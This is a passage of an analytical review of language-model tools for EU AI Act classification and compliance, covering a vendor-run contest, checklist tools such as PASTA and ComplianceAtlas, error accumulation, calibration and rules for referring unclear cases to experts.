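This shows that gpt-5.4 applied the criteria well, but it isn't evidence that the criteria were right. gpt-5.4 was instructed never to question them, and the reviewer used them too, so both would mark the answer "not necessarily" as a fail for the same reason.

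The check is also much better at finding correct answers that gpt-5.4 failed than wrong answers it passed. Fifteen of the 50 judgements were about tone. Of the 35 about correctness, 25 came from cases where gpt-5.4 had failed the answer or contradicted itself, so the reviewer checked at most 11 passing verdicts. If gpt-5.4 wrongly passed one criterion in ten, a sample of 11 passes would still contain no errors 31% of the time.

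An answer can also meet every criterion and still include a false statement that no criterion covers. So although 89% of gpt-5.5's answers with retrieval contained what the experts wanted, the share with no errors could be lower.

### Who took part, and under which law

The organiser, regenold, had a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on AI governance and compliance. It paid for the contest, wrote the questions and chose the judge. The experts had adjusted the criteria after seeing trial answers from general models, including gpt-5.4. This made the marking fairer to answers that were worded differently, but it may have favoured gpt-5.5, which comes from the same company as gpt-5.4. Outsiders can check the evaluation because the team published the benchmark's code.

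Virgolin and colleagues contacted about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and only five took part. Developers who expected to do badly had little reason to enter, so the entries are not a fair sample of the products on sale. Contestants could also have their names removed after seeing their scores. The two with the lowest overall scores did, so a buyer can't tell which products to avoid.

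The contest tested systems on the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, but the evaluations ran until about mid-August, so a system that searched the web after 27 July could have found the current law and lost marks for using it.

One benchmark question concerns an industrial robot with an AI module that slows it down near workers. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess conformity, has already approved the robot under the machinery rules. The manufacturer asks whether the module needs a separate assessment under the AI Act. The expected answer relies on Article 43(3), which makes the AI Act's requirements part of the assessment of the whole product. Since the amendment, most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines, so an assistant that gave this answer today would direct the manufacturer to the wrong rules.

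## Tools that work through checklists and questionnaires

The regenold contest asked each product one question at a time, but a company needs answers to dozens of questions to check a high-risk system against the AI Act. Many tools now collect these answers by working through a list. Some of these tools classify systems, but the ones that researchers have compared with experts are mostly tools for assessing compliance.

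### From an article of law to a verdict

Developers split the law into items small enough to check one by one. The tool then looks for evidence on each item in a document or a completed questionnaire, gives a verdict on it, and combines the verdicts into a report or a score.

Turning the law into checklist questions requires interpretation. Article 11 requires providers to keep the technical documentation of a high-risk system up to date. The checklist for hiring systems in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) splits this duty into several questions, including how often the provider reviews the documentation and whether the provider updates it after changes to the architecture. A provider that doesn't update it after such changes clearly breaches Article 11. But the Act sets no interval for reviews, so a tool that accepts a review every six months but rejects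 a yearly one applies a rule that its developers made up.

Tools can also make errors when finding the evidence. *Simplifying software compliance* (Sovrano, Hine and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple tool that cut documentation into chunks, had ChatGPT score each chunk from 1 to 5 on every question, and kept the highest score. This is reasonable because a provider only has to answer a question once, but it gives long documents more chances of a mistaken high score. If ChatGPT wrongly gave a high score to 5% of irrelevant chunks, a document with ten irrelevant chunks would get at least one wrong high score about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The ChatGPT versions of the time (3.5 and 4) did poorly when judged against three legal experts. DoXpert, a tool that retrieved the relevant paragraphs first, agreed with the experts moderately well.

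### How errors add up

Errors accumulate over a checklist as they do over the six steps of classification, but a checklist has more items. If a tool is 95% accurate on each item and its errors are independent, it gets every item on a 20-item checklist right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

| Accuracy per item | All 20 items right | All 50 items right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 36% | 8% |
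| 90% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 1% | less than 0.01% |

Real errors tend to cluster. A tool that misunderstands a system's purpose may misjudge every item that depends on that purpose. If all 20 verdicts were always right or wrong together, a tool with 95% accuracy per item would get the whole checklist right 95% of the time. The true figure probably lies between the 36% expected if errors were independent and 95%. In either case, the tool averages one wrong verdict per checklist.

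The effect of these errors depends on how the tool combines its verdicts. A strict rule passes a system only if it passes every item. On a 20-item checklist with independent errors at 5% per item, that rule would pass only 36% of fully compliant systems and about 2% of systems with one real gap (0.05 × 0.95¹⁹). An average score can hide serious failures. A system that no human can override might fail only the item on human oversight and still score 95%, although the Act requires a high-risk system to meet every requirement that applies to it.

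### PASTA

Yu Yang, Ig-Jae Kim and Dongwook Yoon presented *PASTA*, a tool for small teams without lawyers, at the CHI conference in April 2026. The user spends about half an hour filling in a model card, a short structured description of the system. Claude Sonnet 4 then compares the sections of the card with the articles of five policies: the AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation, California's privacy law, Colorado's AI law and a Canadian AI bill. Each section-article pair gets a violation score from 0 (none) to 5 (clear violation).

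Comparing every section with every article would mean checking 4,907 pairs. A model therefore first scores each section's relevance to each article, also from 0 to 5, and PASTA skips pairs that score 0 or 1, which leaves 2,204. Yang and colleagues call this a 44.9% reduction, but 44.9% is the share that remains. A full run takes under two minutes and costs about $3. The commercial platforms they list with published prices cost from about $800 to more than $29,000 a month.

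The team hired three licensed attorneys through a freelancing site. The attorneys independently scored 324 pairs, and the team compared PASTA's scores with the median of their scores.

| Measure | Violation scores | Relevance scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the experts | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Within one point of the experts | 94% | 87% |
| Average size of error, in points | 0.28 | 0.54 |
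| Agreement among the experts (1 is perfect) | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The rank correlation is better evidence of agreement with the experts than the 94% of scores within one point. If the experts gave most pairs a 0 or a 1, a tool that always answered 0 would also be within one point most of the time, but its answers would not correlate with theirs. A one-point error in relevance can also matter, because PASTA doesn't check a section that should get a 2 but gets a 1, so any violation in it goes unreported.

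The test covered ten articles of the AI Act and eight sections of the California law, so it provides no evidence on the other three policies. Yang and colleagues also chose the model card sections that PASTA itself had given the highest average violation scores. Sections where PASTA missed violations were therefore less likely to be sampled, so the test is poorly suited to finding missed violations.

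Even so, when the experts saw a serious violation, PASTA tended to give a lower score than they did. Yang and colleagues call this conservative, but in a compliance tool it is lenient. Some of the gap is a statistical effect, because cases that one rater scores at the top of the scale usually get lower scores from any other rater who does not fully agree. Whatever the cause, a user who looks only for scores of 5 will miss serious problems. Marino and colleagues found that the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, was slightly stricter than the experts in AIReg-Bench, so its leniency seems to depend on the task.

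PASTA also scores documents against articles that impose no duty on providers. In the paper's example of typical use, an engineer sees repeated violations of Articles 6 to 9 of the AI Act. No provider can violate Article 7, which empowers the Commission to amend Annex III. A sample of the output gives the name "Crop Health Monitor" a violation score of 3 under an "Article 3". The sample does not name the law, but Article 3 of the AI Act contains definitions, and section 3 of the Canadian bill only limits its scope. PASTA uses whole articles as its items and has no step for checking whether an article requires anything of the user before scoring against it.

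Twelve practitioners tried PASTA on their own systems. They rated its usability slightly above average, and half of them discovered obligations they had not considered. They were more confident in their ability to find issues (4.7 out of 5) than to fix them (3.9). Nobody checked whether those obligations applied to their systems, many of which came from research or coursework.

### Rules for clear evidence and a model for the rest

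*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), by Driouich, Cao and colleagues at the travel technology company Amadeus, describes a tool that reads completed compliance questionnaires and identifies what is missing. The tool distinguishes 20 types of gap in accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight. One type covers systems that a company evaluated before launch but does not monitor in use.

The tool first checks each answer against fixed rules. Each gap type has one list of phrases that suggest the gap and another of phrases that rule it out. An answer that a control exists normally clears the item, unless the supporting note contains a word such as "partially" or "roadmap", which suggests that the control is unfinished. Ambiguous answers that trigger no rule go to a language model, which can choose only from the defined gap types. Finally, a model reviews all the answers together and removes a gap if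 another answer clearly shows that the control exists.

Log retention is the requirement best suited to a rule-based check. Article 19 requires providers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and a rule compares the stated period with six months. A tool based on text similarity represents each passage as a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on the same subject. "We keep logs for four months" and "We keep logs for eight months" therefore get almost identical lists, although only the second period is long enough.

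In the test, this rule had an F1 of 1.00 on retention gaps, compared with 0.23 for a retrieval tool. But the paper's overview of the data lists a retention gap for only one of the nine systems, so the perfect score is based on very few cases. Passing the item also does not prove compliance, because Article 19 requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, which may be longer than six months.

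Two experts, one in AI Act compliance and one in engineering, labelled 41 questionnaire items from the nine systems and found 37 gaps. The strongest baseline was GPT-4o, given descriptions of the gap types and a few worked examples. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Gaps found, of 37 | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with examples | 24 | 29 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
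| ComplianceAtlas | 32 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Both methods always identified the right broad area, such as logging, but they differed in how well they identified the exact type of gap. This matters because each type needs a different repair.

With only 37 gaps, ComplianceAtlas's true recall could be between about 72% and 94%. The range should be wider, because 15 of the 41 items come from a single system, whose answers probably resemble one another.

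Driouich and colleagues report that the rules made no errors on the 68% of cases with clear evidence. If so, all five missed gaps were among the 12 or so that the rules did not handle, and the model found only about seven of those. The tool would then be much less reliable on ambiguous answers, where a company most needs help, than its overall score suggests.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the paper includes no newer model as a baseline. A current model might eliminate much of the difference without any rules.

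The rules may also have had an advantage. Before the test, the team checked its gap types against real questionnaires from six families of AI system, such as vision and ranking. The test questionnaires also come from six families, and the paper does not say whether they are different questionnaires. If some are the same, the team had already seen the wording that its phrase lists had to match. The tool missed one monitoring gap, for example, because the company wrote that it computed its metrics "offline only" and that phrase was not on the list. The team proposes adding the phrase, which would fix this error but would not help when another company describes the same gap in different words.

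### When the rule or the fact is wrong

TERE4AI, a tool by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues, divides the work in a similar way, but for classification. OpenAI's gpt-6-astra proposes facts about a system, each with a quotation from the documentation. The tool discards any fact whose quotation does not appear in the documentation, and a person can correct the rest. A fixed script then works out the risk level and reports which rule decided it.

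This makes a verdict easy to check, but the script can still apply a sound rule to a doubtful fact. It classified a program that outlines organs in medical scans and also predicts body statistics as "high-risk" under the rule on biometric categorisation. Three of five AI ethics experts agreed with the result, one thought the program was banned, and one could not tell. Two of the experts said the documentation alone did not support applying the rule.

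A wrong rule in a checklist misleads every user in the same way. One of the 12 public compliance checkers that Tao and colleagues examined treats all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban covers only police use in public spaces. The provider of a lawful system therefore has to give a false answer to continue.

Chatbots make less predictable errors. One of the checkers, built on OpenAI's models, classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o but correctly classified it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its classification from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected, in this case rightly.

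Writing rules by hand is slow, so some researchers have models do it. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) uses a model to translate regulations into program code, and notes that these translations still often contain inconsistencies and logical mistakes. Its method was more accurate than the best alternatives, by 1.3 percentage points on US telemarketing rules and 1.4 on federal tax law. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) pairs a model with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The combination reasoned more consistently than models alone on Taiwanese financial cases. These results support combining rules with models, but the gains in *Code-as-Auditor* are far smaller than the 30-point F1 gain in ComplianceAtlas, though the comparison is rough because the measures and baselines differ.

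### When the documents are silent

Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026), in *CTRAG*, tested a tool on a much larger set of items, though outside AI law. The tool checks a company's documents against security and other corporate controls, and a Big Four professional services firm has tried it in practice. They used 45 documents from one organisation and 240 controls, such as whether staff have assigned roles for responding to security incidents. Compliance analysts had already marked each control as a pass or a fail.

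For each control, the tool retrieves passages from the documents and asks a model to label the control "compliant", "non-compliant" or "no evidence". Without worked examples, GPT-4 never identified more than 30% of the non-compliant controls. A common disagreement was that analysts let companies meet a control through a cloud provider, which the model did not accept until the team added examples to its instructions. With examples, GPT-4 identified 55% of the non-compliant controls and labelled many of the others "no evidence".

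The team then decided to count "no evidence" as a failure, reasoning that a company that meets a control would normally have documented it. For failures, the final version had 85% recall, 72% precision and an F1 of 78%. These rates imply that the team scored 183 of the controls. The tool caught 64 of 75 failures and wrongly flagged 25 of 108 passes.

The tool was right on about 80% of items. If its errors were independent, it would complete a 20-item checklist without a mistake about 1% of the time. A company that met all 20 controls would, on average, be wrongly marked as failing four or five of them.

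Counting a control as failed when the tool finds no evidence for it suits a first screening, because a person can then ask the company for the missing document. But the tool can also find no evidence because its search failed. When Roman and colleagues cut the documents into very small pieces, the tool found relevant text for only about 22% of the controls, although the documents contained relevant text for about 80%.

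The scores may overstate performance on new documents. The team wrote its examples after studying the model's errors, apparently on the same controls it used for the final test. It also did not measure how closely the analysts agreed with one another. The models are also old, and GPT-4 was the best of those tested. Roman and colleagues report that the tool cut reviewers' work by about 60% at the firm, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the tool's errors the reviewers corrected.

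### What the provider writes about the system

These tools all work from what the provider or another company has written about the AI system, and none of them inspects the system itself. In PASTA's template, for example, the suggested length for the description of human oversight is 30 to 45 words. A provider can describe a stop button in that space, but no one can tell from the description whether the button works or whether anyone has time to press it.

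Documentation often leaves out most of what a tool needs. TERE4AI found three documentation files for a CV-ranking tool and two for the scan program. Of the 44 facts its script can use, 38 remained unknown for the first system and 39 for the second, even though Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues had chosen systems whose files state the facts that decide the classification. *TAI Scan Tool* (2025) presents minimal input as an advantage of its self-assessment system but reports only a qualitative evaluation.

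Questionnaires also depend on the user's answers. Tao and colleagues saw no sign that any of the 12 public checkers tests whether those answers are complete or consistent. Most of the checkers stop after classification, and only four or five cover any given high-risk duty in Articles 9 to 15. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has companies assess their own systems against a list of measures in its *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines*. It calls the result the "theoretical gap".

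A provider can also seek a better result by changing the text instead of the system. One participant in the PASTA study said that if the tool flagged something, they might remove it from the documentation. ComplianceAtlas can penalise candour, because a company that admits it has only "partially" introduced a control triggers a rule that it could avoid by claiming to have finished. CTRAG counts missing information as failure, which removes the reward for deleting text but creates an incentive to make unsupported claims.

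Checking the answers to a questionnaire requires other evidence. If a company claims that it keeps logs for a year, an assessor can ask for one from eleven months ago. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to verification activities of this sort. Among the 12 checkers, COMPL-AI comes closest to testing, because it bases its scores on a model's benchmark results, including resistance to cyberattacks. Those results describe the underlying model, so a hiring product built on it may still lack logs or a way for recruiters to overrule it.

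## Confidence and unclear cases

A wrong classification does less harm if the model flags it as uncertain. If a model classifies 100 systems as "not high-risk" and flags the ten with the lowest confidence, an expert can check those ten instead of all 100. This helps only if the misclassified systems tend to be among those flagged and the expert can determine the correct classification.

### Two kinds of doubt

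A model can be unsure because it lacks knowledge or because the question has no settled answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. They recommend that the model abstain when the question itself is open, whereas better retrieval or more training can supply missing knowledge.

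A model can look up in the amended Act when the rules for Annex III systems start to apply, but not how a court would read a provision that no court has applied. Schnitzer and colleagues give this lack of court rulings as one reason people have trouble applying the Act's definitions.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also treat uncertainty caused by details missing from the question as irreducible. In classification, this uncertainty is often the easiest to remove, because someone can ask the provider for them.

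Two borderline scenarios in the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* combine these doubts. In the first, a system shows users "barely perceptible visual prompts to increase subscription upgrades". Article 5 bans subliminal techniques but does not define "subliminal". Davvetas and colleagues note that a prompt might appear too briefly to affect the user.

That part of the doubt is factual, and the provider could test how users respond. A lawyer would still have to decide whether something barely perceptible works "beyond a person's consciousness", since an attentive user might see it. Whether the harm is significant is also a legal question. The ban applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and the Act sets no amount at which an unwanted subscription meets that test.

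In the second scenario, a system manipulates social media content to influence how people vote. It looks high-risk, because Annex III lists systems intended to influence voting behaviour. It could also be prohibited, because Article 5 bans manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, again if significant harm is likely. It is unclear whether a changed vote counts as such a harm, and therefore whether the provider may sell the system at all. Davvetas and colleagues suggest that the system could be prohibited for a different reason, that voting independently may be a fundamental right. This reason is weak, since Article 5 bans particular practices and not every interference with a right.

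The model had to answer in one word, so it could not express doubt about either case. Davvetas and colleagues noticed more of these borderline scenarios in the prohibited and high-risk categories, where the tested system also scored best. Some of the answers counted as correct may therefore match labels that lawyers would dispute.

### The ambiguity collapse argument

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, March 2026) argues that single answers to open questions do harm even when they are defensible. It defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model picking one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle on a meaning. The argument covers ambiguous terms, which have several distinct meanings, and vague terms, which have one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Significant harm" in Article 5 is vague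 in this sense.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, to test the word's ordinary meaning. It answered yes without qualification, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. Using a model this way assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Most critics question the second assumption, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues question the first, which would remain a problem even if models became perfectly consistent.

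People and institutions also regularly decide what a term means when the law leaves it open, and courts have to. But a judge gives reasons under their own name, and the losing side can appeal. A model gives its interpretation to a huge number of users at once, in confident language, and nobody is accountable for it.

A provider that is told only that a borderline system is "not high-risk" doesn't learn that the case was close or that the system is high-risk under another reading. It therefore has no reason to prepare for an authority that adopts that reading.

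A provider must eventually choose a classification, and a tool that only lists possible readings leaves that decision to the provider. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose, and they object only when the choice causes one of the harms they describe. A model can also give its best answer and state the fact or reading that would change it.

Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments, so it does not establish how often models give definite answers to open questions. In the regenold contest, systems answered "not necessarily" when the answer key required a clear no, which is evidence that models do not always do this. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* reports that the organisers had already seen general models give this answer while they were writing the questions.

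The contest also supports part of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' argument. They blame collapse partly on training and evaluation that penalise hedging, and the contest marked these hedged answers wrong. But hedging does not help identify hard cases if a model hedges on everything, and gpt-5.5 also hedged about a use that is plainly not on the Annex III list. Its hedging was therefore not a reliable sign of real doubt.

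*Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of experiments on legal interpretation, reports that leading models' answers correlate to some degree with people's judgements, but that the models can still give implausible answers when asked for a yes or no. A company that wants to know when a classification is uncertain should therefore allow answers other than yes or no.

### Finding the unclear cases

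The simplest method is to ask a model how unclear a rule is, but this seems to work badly. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, compared such ratings with real disagreement among people. They wrote 20 university speech policies, from vague to precise, and had 30 American adults judge each one against 20 real campus disputes. For each policy and dispute, they computed a disagreement score:

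d = 4x(1 − x)

Here x is the average verdict, counting "permitted" as 1 and "prohibited" as 0. If the raters split 15 to 15, x is 0.5 and d is 1. If they split 27 to 3, x is 0.9 and d is 0.36. A policy's ambiguity is the average of d over all the disputes.

Models' direct ratings of ambiguity correlated only weakly with the disagreement among real people. A second method did better, with a rank correlation of 0.48. In this method, one model invented stakeholders with opposing interests, another judged each dispute from each stakeholder's point of view, and the disagreement among these simulated raters was the measure of ambiguity. On a set of policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the right order.

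The correlation of 0.48 is moderate and comes from 20 policies in one field. The method might still suit the AI Act, though Dong and colleagues did not test it on AI regulation. A company could have a model judge its system from the perspectives of the provider's lawyer, a market surveillance authority and a rejected job applicant, and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning.

Disagreement between models can also reveal an open question. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), models translated legal provisions into formal rules, and the researchers looked for cases where the translations gave different results. One case involved the Article 5 ban on systems that infer people's race from biometric data, which has an exception for "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Four models read the exception as covering any law enforcement use, while the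 other four also required that the police had acquired the data lawfully, a condition that appears earlier in the same sentence.

The researchers took no position on which reading is right. This is a good case to refer to a lawyer, who could immediately see what the dispute was about. But in another case, the disagreement came from a mistake in one model's translation. When models disagree, a person therefore still has to check whether the law is unclear or a model is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because models can all give the same answer to an open question.

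### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into groups, or bins, by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n(b) ÷ N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

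Here n(b) is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model classifies 100 systems. It gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 with 65% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09. All of the calibration error comes from the more confident verdicts, which a company is least likely to check.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence scores don't help anyone find its errors. For example, a model that gave every verdict 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time would have an ECE of 0, but nobody could tell from its scores which verdicts to check.

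An overall calibration score can also hide large errors on one class of cases. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models for content moderation. Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.030 on harmful posts and 0.730 on harmless ones, which it often flagged as harmful with high confidence. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE, 0.127, but missed more harmful posts than any other model tested. A company that wants to avoid missing high-risk systems should therefore check a model's calibration on those systems specifically.

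Unclear cases also make calibration hard to measure, because it compares confidence with correct answers and an open question doesn't have one. A reasonable substitute for the correct answer is the share of competent readers who would choose each category. If three lawyers in ten would call a system high-risk, the ideal estimate is about 30%. Measuring this takes several expert opinions on each system, and these would often differ, as they did in AIReg-Bench.

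A search in early December 2026 found no study that directly measured calibration on classification under the AI Act. Models in the regenold contest did not have to state their confidence. AIReg-Bench comes closest, but its models rated the probability of compliance, not the probability that a system belongs to a legal category.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on subjects other than AI regulation and found that they were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If this also holds for the AI Act, models will be most overconfident about borderline systems.

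### When no option is correct

The most relevant experiment on abstention uses American case law. In the CaseHOLD test, a model reads an excerpt from a court opinion that cites an earlier case, then picks which of five holdings, or legal conclusions, the court was citing that case for. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the right answer in 31% of the items by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

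In a pilot with 1,000 random items, GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. When none of the holdings offered was correct, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.29. Two decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, had ECEs of 0.07 and 0.08 on the same items.

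Demir then counted every answer with a confidence below 0.90 as an abstention. This cut wrong picks to about the same level as letting a decision model veto doubtful answers. So GPT-6 Luna's confidence scores were informative, although far too high.

To find a confidence threshold that works, someone has to run the model on cases with known answers and count the errors at each level of confidence. The wrong picks averaged 0.91, so at least 70% of them would have passed a threshold of 0.70, which a user might reasonably have chosen. A threshold of 0.90 that worked for one model on American holdings could be too low for another model, or for the AI Act.

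The main study asked ten models to answer all 5,314 items, this time without asking the text-generating models for their confidence. The table shows four of the ten.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was correct | Abstained when one was correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Jev, a decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |

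Jev made the fewest wrong picks but declined to answer about a quarter of the questions that had a correct answer. When Demir accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only if a second decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%, but unnecessary reviews, where a person had to look at an item that did have a correct holding, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

Every CaseHOLD item in this study has a right answer, even if it is "none of these", so the study tests whether a model detects that the answer is missing, not whether it detects that the law is unsettled. The study also does not concern AI regulation. The closest equivalents under the AI Act are a description that omits the deciding fact and a form that offers no suitable category. The tendency to pick something anyway probably carries over to these cases, but the percentages do not, because they come from one type of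 question and one prompt. The text-generating models were also mostly cheap and run on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models of December 2026 may do better.

### Confident answers about changed law

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, August 2026) tested whether models confidently apply superseded rules in Indian contract law. The consumer versions of three systems were given 60 short cases. For each case, they had to give a definitive verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence from 1 to 10. The main measure was the share of all 60 cases that a system got wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10.

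| System | Right, of 60 | Wrong with confidence 9 or 10 | Right on the ten cases about recent law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 4 (6.7%) | 7 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 9 (15.0%) | 6 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 (31.7%) | 5 |

Meta AI's confidence was 9 or 10 on all 19 of its errors, so none of them could be identified by low confidence. The three systems' average confidence was between 8.8 and 9.4, although their accuracy ranged from 68% to 88%.

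The evidence about superseded rules is weaker. Only ten cases tested a 2018 amendment that made it easier to force someone to carry out a contract, which had previously been at the court's discretion. Each system got only one fewer of these right than of the preceding ten, which covered damages and contract terms. Most of each system's errors were in the other 50 cases. John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments in the training data outweigh the newer rule, but they acknowledge that their test cannot establish this.

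One case combines both kinds of doubt. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ruled that the amendment did not apply to older contracts, but in 2024 it recalled that ruling, which reopened the question. Meta AI lacked information about the recall and treated the question as settled, with a confidence of 10 out of 10.

The systems were prompted to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict. John and colleagues note that this may have raised the confidence scores, and that their error rate does not measure calibration.

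This study doesn't concern AI regulation either, but the same mistakes are plausible with the AI Act because much of the writing about it predates the 2026 amendment. The study gives no estimate of how common they would be, or of how often a model would still make them when given the current text.

### A rule for referring cases

A company needs to turn a model's confidence into a decision. It can clear a system as not high-risk, treat it as high-risk, or refer it to an expert. The best choice depends on the probability that the system is high-risk and on how serious each mistake would be.

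As an illustration, suppose that wrongly clearing a high-risk system carries a loss of 100, wrongly treating a system as high-risk carries a loss of 10, and an expert review that is always right carries a loss of 2. If p is the probability that the system is high-risk, the expected loss is 100p for clearing it, 10(1 − p) for treating it as high-risk, and 2 for sending it to review.

- Clearing is cheapest when 100p is less than 2, so when p is below 2%.
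- Treating the system as high-risk is cheapest when 10(1 − p) is less than 2, so when p is above 80%.
- Between 2% and 80%, the company should refer the system.

| Probability of high risk | Cost of clearing | Cost of treating as high-risk | Cost of review | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | Clear |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 2 | Refer |
| 50% | 50 | 5 | 2 | Refer |
| 90% | 90 | 1 | 2 | Treat as high-risk |

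A model that has to give one answer would clear a system with a 10% chance of being high-risk, because the system is very probably not high-risk. Under these assumptions, clearing it would be five times as bad as reviewing it. Similarly, when Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models was to send more than half of the items to a person.

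The costs also depend on whose losses are included. If the provider of a hiring tool skips the high-risk duties, the applicants it rejects bear much of the harm. A provider that considered only its own losses might put the cost of a wrong clearance at 20, and would then clear systems with up to a 10% chance of being high-risk. Demir argues that the user of a legal tool, not the vendor, should choose how much risk to accept. In AI regulation, the people affected by a system also have an interest in that choice.

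The rule assumes that the expert can find the right answer. If the law is unsettled, the expert may only confirm that each answer has about a 50% chance of being right. Treating the system as high-risk then has an expected cost of 5, on top of the 2 already spent on the review. Under these figures, a company that knows in advance that the question is unsettled would spend less by treating the system as high-risk from the start, unless an expert could suggest a product change that avoids the question.

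This caution works when the doubt is whether a system is high-risk, but not when the system may be banned, as with the one that manipulates social media to sway voters. Meeting every high-risk duty would not make a banned system lawful, so the provider of that system needs legal advice before going any further.

A company should apply the rule for when to abstain in its own software rather than rely on the model to apply it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gave models the option to abstain and raised the penalty for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. But the models also failed to abstain when the penalty made abstaining the better choice.

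### How overconfidence defeats the rule

The rule uses the probability that a system is high-risk, but a model usually gives its confidence in its own answer. If a model gives 91% confidence in "not high-risk", the chance of high risk is 9%, which is enough to refer the system. Only a confidence above 98% clears it. This strict limit gives some protection against mild overconfidence, but none against a wrong answer given with full confidence. A confidence of 10 out of 10, like Meta AI's on the recalled ruling, would clear a system. A ten-point scale is also too coarse for this rule, since it has no step between 90% and 100%.

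Suppose a model gives each of 200 systems a 1% chance of being high-risk, when 10 of them (5%) are. The rule clears all 200. The company expects two mistakes, costing 200, but makes ten, costing 1,000. Sending every system to an expert would have cost 400. Yet the model's probabilities were off by only four percentage points. That is an ECE of 0.04, which is better than that of either decision model in Demir's pilot.

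Overconfidence that a system is high-risk does less damage. If a model gives a group of systems a 90% chance of being high-risk but only 60% of them are, the company treats them all as high-risk at an average cost of 4 each, twice the cost of review.

A low ECE is therefore not enough evidence to let a model clear systems. The company needs to know how many of the systems the model clears are really high-risk. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) measures error this way for content moderation and similar tasks, using only the cases a model has cleared and setting the threshold with separate labelled data.

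If experts check a random sample of 149 cleared systems and find none that are high-risk, the company can be 95% confident that it meets the 2% limit, meaning that fewer than 2% of all cleared systems are high-risk. If the share were 2%, a sample of that size would contain no high-risk systems less than 5% of the time (0.98¹⁴⁹). If the experts find one, the same conclusion requires a sample of at least 236. At 2 per review, checking 149 systems costs 298, and the company would have to repeat the check when it changes the model or the law changes.

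## AI systems certifying other AI systems

Referring doubtful cases to an expert leaves a person in charge of the verdict. But a provider or certifier could skip the expert and treat a language model's verdict as proof that a system is lawful or safe. The effect would depend on whether the verdict replaced an outside check, which the AI Act requires for some high-risk systems, or the provider's own assessment, which it allows for the rest.

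### Where a model's verdict could stand in for a certificate

| Decision | Who makes it | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| A system on the Annex III list is exempt under Article 6(3) | Provider | None |
| A high-risk system in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III complies | Provider, by internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| A biometric system complies, and the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Provider or notified body | Only if the provider chooses it |
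| A biometric system complies, but the provider has not fully applied such standards | Notified body (Annex VII) | Yes |
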